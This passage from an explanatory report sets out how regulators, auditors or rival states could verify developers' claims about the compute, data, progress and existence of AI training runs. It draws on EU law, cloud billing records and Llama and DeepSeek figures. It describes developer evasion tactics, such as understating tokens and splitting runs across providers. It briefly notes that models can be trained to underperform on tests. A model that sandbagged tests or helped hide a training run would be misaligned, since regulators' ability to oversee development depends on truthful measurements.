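# How a regulator could verify developers' claims about the size and progress of training runs

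## What developers report about a training run, and what a check must establish

Verifying an AI training run means checking, from outside, what a developer claims about a model it is training. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or another state. The need for such checks is recent. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to the size of a training run, and in 2026 some of the largest developers announced that they had paused or postponed runs. Regulators mostly take the reported figures on trust, because the developer usually both takes the measurements and writes the report. Researchers have proposed ways to check these claims, ranging from arithmetic on the developer's own numbers to cryptographic proofs. Judging these methods requires some understanding of how a run works and exactly what the developer has claimed.

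### How a training run proceeds

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the program produces gibberish. Training software feeds it batches of text, divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software scores the predictions with a single number, the loss, which falls as they improve. The software then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Each such adjustment is called an update, or step, and the next batch starts from the changed weights.

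A training run updates the model's weights repeatedly for weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring the chips used for training, describes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together to compute thousands or millions of updates. The largest runs have since grown well past that. The chips need very fast links because a large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so the chips must exchange results at every step.

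Chips also fail, so the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and usually of the optimiser's state (the running averages that the update rule uses). After a crash, the run resumes from the last checkpoint. Engineers can also go back to an older checkpoint, change the data or settings, and continue from there, so what a developer calls "a run" may have several branches.

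Most of these steps traditionally belong to pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and updates make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

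### Why regulators count FLOP

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips perform for it. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model with more weights needs more FLOP per training step, and a larger dataset means more steps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute because it combines model size and data size in one number. The Commission considers this number reasonably straightforward for companies to estimate but an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

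European law sets its main training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take about twelve days.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, add some practical advantages of measuring compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the figure rises with cost and so singles out the richest companies, and a third party such as a cloud provider could check it without seeing trade secrets. They also report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because newer models also gain ability from reinforcement learning, from training text written by other models, and from extra computation while answering a question. Frequent updates also make it hard to say where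 one model ends and the next begins. Two honest developers could therefore report different totals for the same work. They recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to weight updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions.

### Four claims

A developer who reports on a run can make up to four separate claims, and a check has to establish something different for each.

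The simplest claim a developer makes about a training run is how much compute it has used so far. A developer close to a legal threshold has an incentive to undercount, for instance by leaving out reinforcement learning or an abandoned branch of the run. The verifier therefore needs both a total and an agreed list of what it includes.

Some claims concern the data a model was trained on. A regulator might care about copyright or, to use Shavit's example, whether the training text contained code for breaking into computers. The verifier wants to confirm both that the declared data went into the run and that nothing else did. The datasets are vast, and developers guard them closely.

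The third claim concerns progress, meaning how many steps the run has completed, which stage it has reached, and which checkpoint is the latest. The most obvious way for a developer to cheat is to present an old checkpoint as the current one, so a check has to tie a checkpoint to a particular run and date. Developers can also report progress through the loss. Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data, and published Anthropic's pre-training loss curve in December 2026 after Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, had published his company's. Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Such limits would give developers a motive to misreport the loss. The loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a model could improve a great deal in that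 stage with no change in its reported figure.

The last claim is that the developer has no undeclared run, meaning no other training run and no unreported branch of the declared one. This is the hardest claim to check. The claims about compute, data and progress concern a run that exists, so the developer can hand over a checkpoint or a stretch of data for the verifier to test. The developer has nothing similar to hand over for a run that never happened, so the verifier has to account for every sufficiently large group of chips that the developer owns or rents, over the whole period.

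Small gaps in such accounts can hide a large training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second. In ninety days they can perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Two per cent of that is roughly 1.6 × 10^25, which is above the European line, so a verifier who had accounted for 98 per cent of the chips' activity would still not have ruled out a secret run big enough to trigger the law. A secret branch is even harder to rule out, because it starts from a checkpoint of the declared run, which has already used most of the compute.

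Shavit proposes ruling out undeclared runs by accounting for the developer's chips. Inspectors would sample the chips at random, and the developer would have to show which declared run each sampled chip's recorded activity belonged to. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could own more than they declared. Shavit points out that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to locate many of them. Even in principle, then, a run small enough to fit on untracked chips would escape notice. Erben and colleagues likewise treat undeclared runs as a separate problem from checking declared amounts. For the two problems together, they discuss comparing different ways of measuring compute, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters.

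Enforcing a single rule may require checking several of these claims. Shavit gives the example of a rule that a model trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code must not exceed a set score on certain tests. To enforce this rule, a regulator would need trustworthy figures for compute, data and progress, and a developer could still break the rule in a run it had not disclosed.

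### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act is the only set of rules in force in December 2026 that can require a developer to report figures on an unfinished training run. It applies to "providers", organisations that develop a general-purpose AI model and place it on the market. Under *Article 51*, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk.

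*Article 52* then requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition or will meet it. Recital 112, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, explains the early trigger by noting that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. The Commission can therefore receive the notice during a run or before it starts. But the provider sends it only once, and the article sets no schedule for later progress reports. The Commission may also classify a model without having been notified, if it becomes aware that the model exists.

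Providers must record more detail in their technical documentation, which *Article 53* requires them to keep up to date and supply to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the training process, and the Act's Annex XI lists its minimum contents, including the compute used, the training time, the energy consumption and the origin and main characteristics of the data. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines, says these duties apply from the start of pre-training, so the documentation should exist during the run. Article 53 also lets the Commission set calculation methods to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable".

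If the Commission has doubts, Article 91 allows it to request that documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, with access that can include source code. Neither article mentions inspecting data centres or reading records from the chips.

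The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, only took effect on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Commission notice hosted by Sorbonne University. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that never leaves the company that trained it, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market.

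Three American states have passed laws on the largest developers, but none requires reports on the compute, data or progress of a training run under way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models above 10^26 FLOP. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. Its closest equivalent to a report on a run under way is a periodic summary, sent to a state office, of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors might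 well look at training records, but only once a year and mostly after the runs have finished.

The United States briefly had a federal rule about runs in progress. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies developing models above 10^26 FLOP to report to the government on an ongoing basis about current and planned training. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to disclose the location and computing power of those clusters. A check on undeclared runs would start from this sort of inventory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

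### Outside auditors and Anthropic's delayed run

A voluntary accord replaced it in late 2026. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the accord with the White House in September, and in early December they accepted dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

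It is also not settled what auditors would examine. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found no standard for a rigorous AI audit, even as developers were proposing that auditors confirm whether a slowdown is real. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That is too late to learn about a run in progress. Anthropic now gives "embedded evaluators" access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe models during training. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information these evaluators should have. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural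 capture".

A real case followed within weeks, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November 2026. In it he announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay the same day, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced Amodei's passage on it in full. Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

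There is no particular reason to disbelieve this announcement, but regulators and the public currently have no way to confirm it. It claims that pre-training has not begun and that no equivalent run is going on under another name. Idle chips would be some evidence for this, but Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its chips would probably be busy either way. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The stakes here may therefore be small, but a treaty or statute built on such pauses would face the same verification problem.

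Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access, so METR's staff could presumably find out whether a training run had started. They might not be able to publish what they found, because the same announcement names compute and training information as commercially sensitive, something Anthropic would share with evaluators but not with the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred. Rival developers may not accept METR's word either. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that industry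 sceptics point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made a claim about its training that outsiders had to take on trust. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach had forced the company to pause model training.

### Regulators, rival states and the covert adversary

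How much evidence is enough depends on who is checking. Shavit distinguishes domestic oversight, in which a government checks companies on its own territory, from international oversight, in which a state checks companies or governments abroad. A domestic regulator can require companies to keep records, seek civil or criminal penalties for false ones, and hear from whistleblowers. A state checking abroad has none of these powers except by agreement, and it has to expect a far more capable opponent that might tamper with software, hardware or the supply of chips. States have accepted intrusive checks before when each wanted assurance about the other. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles.

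In both situations Shavit models the developer as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. Such a developer may gain from breaking the rule, but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption makes verification much more manageable, because the verifier only has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, rather than make cheating impossible.

A simple model shows how likely detection must be to deter a secret run. Let G be the run's value to the developer if nobody notices, L the developer's loss if caught, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating benefits the developer on average when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, so deterrence requires p to exceed G / (G + L). Under the AI Act, the fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. If a secret run were worth 10 per cent of turnover and a 3 per cent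 fine were the only loss, the chance of detection would have to exceed 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Prosecution, lost customers and disgrace all raise L and so lower the chance required. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation suggests why a domestic regulator with serious penalties can rely on imperfect evidence, while a state that can impose little on a rival needs near certainty, especially when the gain from cheating may look enormous.

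The assumption of a covert adversary, one that wants to avoid being seen to cheat, does not hold for a government that no longer minds. Against such a government, verification can provide only early warning.

The same evidence can also be more convincing to one verifier than to another. An American cloud company's records might well satisfy a regulator in Washington, who could prosecute the company for falsifying them. Officials in Beijing could not prosecute the company, and would have to wonder whether the US government had asked it to falsify the records.

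## Comparing a developer's own figures with one another

A regulator can check a reported compute total without new equipment by having the developer calculate it in two or three separate ways and seeing whether the results agree. The developer can calculate it from the chips used and how long they ran, from the size of the model and its training data, or from the electricity the data centre used. If the developer has made a mistake or altered only one of the figures, the totals will probably not match.

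### The two formulas

The hardware formula is:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most FLOP a chip can perform per second, according to its data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as the usual range for language models.

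Halving the number of bits a chip uses to store each number roughly doubles its peak speed but reduces precision. For the H100, the chip used for many 2024 models, NVIDIA gives a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second in a common 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. A verifier who confuses the two formats will therefore get the peak speed wrong by a factor of two.

The parameter formula (parameters are another name for weights) needs no information about chips:

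training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP per weight for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

This rule suits dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the verifier should count only the active weights. The rule also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text.

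### Both formulas applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published nearly all the figures needed to calculate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion weights and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total Meta reports. Erben and colleagues did a more detailed calculation, which accounted for the roughly 5 per cent of training that used very long texts, and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

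Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which would take about 78 days on 16,384 chips, the most Meta used. In the main configuration, each chip sustained about 400 trillion FLOP a second, which Meta calculates as 41 per cent utilisation. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds and by that speed gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 17 per cent above the total calculated from the parameter count. Interruptions explain some of the gap, since Meta puts effective training time at a little over 90 per cent. Subtracting a tenth leaves 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

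Agreement between the hardware formula and the parameter formula is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers usually measure utilisation by multiplying the tokens a cluster processes each second by the FLOP each token requires, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. When a verifier puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving FLOP per token times tokens, which is the parameter formula.

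A verifier can avoid this circularity by calculating utilisation from the developer's figures instead of assuming it. At peak speed, 30.84 million H100 hours would yield 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The total calculated from Meta's parameter count is about 35 per cent of that, which is within the usual range. It is a little below the 41 per cent Meta recorded while the run was going smoothly, as one would expect after breakdowns. The developer would have needed to explain a result of 5 per cent or 90 per cent.

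The peak figure is also useful on its own, because no run can exceed it. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own fairly small models, applies both methods from the annex to the European Commission's guidelines. The chips used to train its larger model could have performed at most 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the European threshold of 10^25, whatever their utilisation. The developer's best estimate was 4.6 × 10^23, using utilisation measured stage by stage on a smaller model. Assuming a flat 30 per cent would have given a total 2.2 times lower. For a run close to the threshold, the choice of utilisation figure could decide whether the law's stricter duties apply.

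### Energy as a third route

Electricity use gives a separate estimate of chip-hours. The verifier takes the energy the data centre used during the run, subtracts the share used by cooling and other equipment, and divides by the power each chip draws. The hardware formula then converts chip-hours to FLOP.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours correspond to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the building's meter had shown 32.4 gigawatt-hours and a verifier knew only that the building used between 1.3 and 1.7 times as much energy as its chips. The verifier would infer between 27 and 36 million chip-hours, or 3.9 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP at Meta's reported speed. Even this loose estimate would expose a developer that had reported a tenth of its true total.

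The method works only with a meter reading, and published energy and emissions figures are often not based on one. Meta's model card gives emissions of 420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide for its three Llama 3.1 models. Each figure comes to about 290 tonnes per million chip-hours, so Meta almost certainly multiplied its chip-hours by a constant. *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes Meta's account of the calculation for the earlier Llama 2. Meta used the chips' rated power and left out cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. An energy figure calculated from the reported chip-hours will always agree with them, even if they are false. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions for many models, starts from the parameter formula, so its results cannot be used to check that formula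 either. The AI Act's documentation rules accept "known or estimated" energy consumption, so a regulator who wants an independent check would have to ask for a metered figure.

Energy use also doesn't always track FLOP closely. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) measured the energy and FLOP used to run trained image classifiers. The two rose together among models of the same architecture but showed little correlation across architectures. The relationship may differ during training, but a verifier would be wise to calibrate the energy estimate on a similar model.

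### A run that has not finished

The same calculation works part-way through a run, using the tokens processed so far instead of the final total. A developer may report progress in steps, but steps are a poor substitute for tokens because the batch size can change. Meta planned 1.2 million steps for Llama 3.1 405B. It briefly used 4 million tokens a step, then 8 million until the run reached 2.87 trillion tokens, and 16 million after that. By step 600,000, halfway through the schedule, the model had processed about 6.7 trillion tokens, or 43 per cent of its data, using about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

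The verifier can then check whether the declared chips had time to do this much computation. At 400 trillion FLOP a second each, 16,384 chips need about 29 days to perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 32 days if they train for 90 per cent of the time. Even at peak speed they would need nearly 12 days, so a developer with this cluster could not have reached step 600,000 in ten. If the developer took sixty days, it would need to explain how the chips spent about a month of that time. On the same assumptions, Llama would have crossed the European threshold after 4.1 trillion tokens, about 20 days in.

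Regular reports would make the check more precise. Allowing for interruptions, this cluster should process about 1.5 trillion tokens a week. Small dips are normal. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, and midday heat slowed the chips enough to vary throughput by 1 to 2 per cent over a day. The regulator would have reason to ask about a lasting fall of 20 per cent, because the developer might have moved a fifth of the chips to other work. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers declare their chip numbers, expected utilisation, planned duration and milestones before training begins, which would give the regulator a forecast to compare with later reports.

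### How much disagreement to accept

Even when a developer reports honestly, the two formulas rarely give exactly the same total. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models with enough published detail and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and suggest that a regulator could ask the developer to justify each estimate and disclose its inputs.

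A tenfold limit on the gap between the two totals could let a developer near a legal threshold get under it by understating one of them. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean of the two totals (the square root of their product) as the official figure. Suppose a run used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer reports this correctly by the hardware route but understates its tokens, so that the parameter route gives 6 × 10^24. The totals differ by a factor of only 2.5, well within the limit, and their geometric mean is 9.5 × 10^24, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Using the larger total as the official figure would remove the incentive to understate only one.

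The test cannot catch a developer that lies consistently, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. If Meta had wanted to present Llama as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it could have declared 3.7 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, 7.3 million chip-hours instead of 30.84 million, and an energy figure reduced to match. All the estimates would then agree. A developer could not easily lie about the number of weights, because a verifier can count them in a checkpoint, and a large cluster is hard to hide when its owner has publicized it. But the token count and the chip-hours may exist only in the developer's records. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills offer an outside record of the hours.

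The check is still worth making because it catches careless errors and forces a dishonest developer to falsify several records so that they agree. It takes little more than an analyst's time, and EU regulators already have the power to request the information it needs.

### Inferring compute from performance

The model itself provides evidence beyond the developer's paperwork. Researchers have found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, and that loss predicts scores on many tests. Companies use these regularities, called scaling laws, to forecast how good a model will be. A verifier could use them in reverse, measuring a model's loss or test scores to estimate how much compute went into training it.

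Meta's forecast for Llama shows how this works. Meta researchers trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and fitted a line relating compute to the probability the models gave to correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. They then used these models and the older Llama 2 family to fit an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the test score. They extrapolated to a run thousands of times larger and slightly underestimated the final score.

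Running the method backwards is much less precise, especially near the top of the S-curve, where scores barely change. The fine-tuned 70-billion-weight Llama scored 94.8 per cent on ARC Challenge and the 405-billion-weight version scored 96.9, although the larger model took roughly six times the compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a Joint Research Centre series, includes a study that combines many tests into a single measure of capability, which should help when one test saturates. Loss does not saturate in the relevant range, and a verifier could measure it on a checkpoint part-way through a run. However, the checkpoint may look less trained than it is, because developers usually make the updates smaller towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further.

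Better methods cause a larger error, because Meta's scaling law held for Meta's data, architecture and training recipe, and another developer may get more from each FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better after 2.788 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of Llama's total, on chips the paper describes as inferior. A regulator who judged DeepSeek's figure by Llama's would have accused DeepSeek of hiding 90 per cent of its compute. A newer model also does not necessarily mean a larger run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

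A model can also gain ability from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student's skill partly reflects the compute used to train the teacher. Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, can have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on such data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion weights from 45 to 68 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, using about 2 per cent of the model's original training compute. On this evidence, a high score does not prove that a developer has under-reported its compute. Developers can also train a model to do badly on a test, so a low score does not rule out under-reporting. Erben and colleagues therefore treat a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute as a reason to investigate further.

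### DeepSeek-V3 and the scope of a figure

DeepSeek's figures agree with one another fairly well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The parameter formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOP a second. If the H800 has the H100's peak speeds, that is 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 17 per cent of the 8-bit one. DeepSeek mixed the two formats, so the utilisation lies between those figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's reported total of 2.8 million.

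The report also gives a cost of $5.576 million, which assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It says this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. This omission greatly affects comparisons with another company's whole budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of the models it released. DeepSeek's figure is about 900 times smaller than OpenAI's total but about 90 times smaller than its spending on final runs. The second comparison is still rough because OpenAI's final runs produced several models.

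A compute total can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek's final run was about a third of the European threshold. If its experiments had used nine times as much compute as that run, which is the ratio implied by Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, the total would have been about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. Outsiders do not know DeepSeek's real ratio. DeepSeek could honestly report either the final run or the total, so the regulator has to specify which one it wants.

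### What counts as training compute

Erben and colleagues' default rule for counting compute includes a computation if it directly updated the final model's weights or created training inputs that depended on that model's state at the time. The rule leaves out failed experiments, abandoned branches, data preparation and the training of auxiliary models that write data. The verifier therefore needs to confirm that a branch the developer calls abandoned contributed nothing to the final weights, which requires a record of which checkpoint came from which.

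Counting the compute used to generate training inputs can greatly increase the total. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations before each move, and about 10^11 FLOP to train on the move. Counting the search therefore makes the total roughly 540 times larger. Erben and colleagues would count it, because the games were useful mainly to the version of the program that played them.

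Reinforcement learning on language models raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes six. If a model writes ten attempts at a problem and the developer trains on one, the computation comes to 26 FLOP per weight for each token of the chosen attempt, but a simple application of the parameter formula would give six. It is unclear whether the other nine attempts belong in the developer's total. Erben and colleagues exclude outputs that never feed into an update, but a developer may need to compare all ten attempts to choose one. Hardware records would include all the computation either way, so a gap between the two estimates could come from a disagreement about what to count as well as from a false figure.

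Distillation and synthetic data also fit the rule awkwardly. If a teacher model supplies its detailed predictions during the student's training, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. If the teacher only generates text that any developer could reuse, they would count neither. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from a DeepSeek model in the R1 series, whose training compute does not appear in V3's total. Recital 111 of the AI Act, by contrast, lists generating synthetic data among the activities that contribute to cumulative compute.

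Leaving out small items can also bring a reported total below a threshold. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer could then report a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as slightly under 10^25. Regulators can limit this by asking for an itemised total that also lists the excluded work, with a rough figure for each item.

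## Records held by cloud providers and data-centre operators

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and sells computing time. (The AI Act uses "provider" for the developer of a model.) The cloud provider measures each customer's use for billing, so it has a figure for chip-hours that does not come from the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators use these records to check developers' reports. The proposal is modelled on banking, where the law requires private companies to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

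### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several large and small ones. They concluded that providers already collect most of what a regulator would need to estimate how much compute a customer uses.

| Record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, bank details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
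| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Traffic between machines, power use | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most useful because a customer can hardly use 20,000 chips while paying for 2,000. The provider also knows which machines have fast links to each other, and so which could have worked on the same large run. It meters data entering and leaving the cluster, which can suggest whether machines elsewhere took part.

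Provider records show almost nothing about training data or checkpoints. Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take up about 60 terabytes as plain text, at four bytes a token. A provider could see a transfer of that size, but it could not tell whether the files held web pages, computer code or video. It might also notice a customer saving a very large file without knowing whether it contained the latest weights, or any weights. Providers promise not to look inside customers' files except to keep the cluster running or when legally required, and Heim and colleagues do not want to change that.

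### From a rental record to a ceiling on compute

The number of chips a customer rents, multiplied by the rental hours and each chip's peak speed, gives the most compute the customer could have used. Heim and colleagues call the customer's available compute its "compute budget". The customer may have used this compute for one training run, for several smaller runs, or for running finished models for its users, so the budget is only an upper limit on the size of any single run.

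A developer that rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days has 28.8 million chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second each, the chips could perform about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. At the usual utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, a training run using every chip for all 60 days would take between 2.1 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the developer reports a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the European threshold and 9 per cent of the budget. The report could be true if the developer used most of the chips for something else, but it would have to explain what. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare to the provider how they are using the chips. The provider would compare the declaration with its records and refer unexplained differences to the regulator. For example, if the developer said it had used most of the chips to serve the public, the provider should have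 recorded steady internet traffic, whereas large training runs exchange little data with the outside world.

A ceiling on computation is more conclusive for a small customer. At the same peak speed, 2,000 H100s rented for 50 days could perform at most 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a regulator could rule out a run above the threshold on those chips without questioning the customer. Using the 8-bit peak would double the ceiling and put it above the threshold, so the rules would have to specify which peak to use. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With the 16-bit peak, about 38,000 would be enough for the same duration and utilisation.

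A regulator can use the same record to check claims about progress. Ten days into the 60-day rental, the 20,000 chips could have performed at most 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that claimed 3 × 10^25 by then must have either exaggerated or also used other chips. The bill is less helpful for confirming a pause, because a customer pays for reserved chips whether or not it uses them.

Providers can set a tighter upper limit on a run's computation by using measurements from the machines, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed. The result is still only an upper limit, because the provider does not know which operations contributed to the run. Heim and colleagues nevertheless judge this kind of accounting feasible with current tools for large pre-training runs. The extra cost should be modest, since billing already requires most of the data.

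### Knowing the customer

A ceiling applies to one customer, so the provider has to know who the customer really is. Know-your-customer rules require banks to check their clients' identities. For riskier clients, banks may also commission reports on the "beneficial owner", the person or company that ultimately controls the account. Heim and colleagues recommend similar checks for anyone renting enough chips to train a leading model. Few customers rent that many, so providers could investigate each one thoroughly. They would need to, because a determined customer can supply false details, and AI has made convincing fake documents easier to produce.

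The United States began to build such a scheme under Executive Order 14110, before President Trump revoked it. The order told American cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained very large models and to report them to the Department of Commerce, which proposed detailed rules in early 2024. Domestic developers only had to report their own runs. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to identify domestic customers too, so that the government could check those reports.

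Know-your-customer records can also help a regulator look for undeclared runs. Erben and colleagues describe a scheme in which providers would record the ownership and stated purpose of every customer above a compute threshold. A regulator that suspected a company of hiding a run could then look the company up. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a report on export controls, recommends that the American government also monitor compute use below such a threshold, partly to catch customers who split their work to avoid reporting it.

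### Runs split between providers

Dividing a run in this way is called structuring, after the practice of breaking a large bank payment into small ones. A developer could keep each provider's share below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by using only a few providers. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so if four providers had split the run equally, each would have seen only 9.5 × 10^24.

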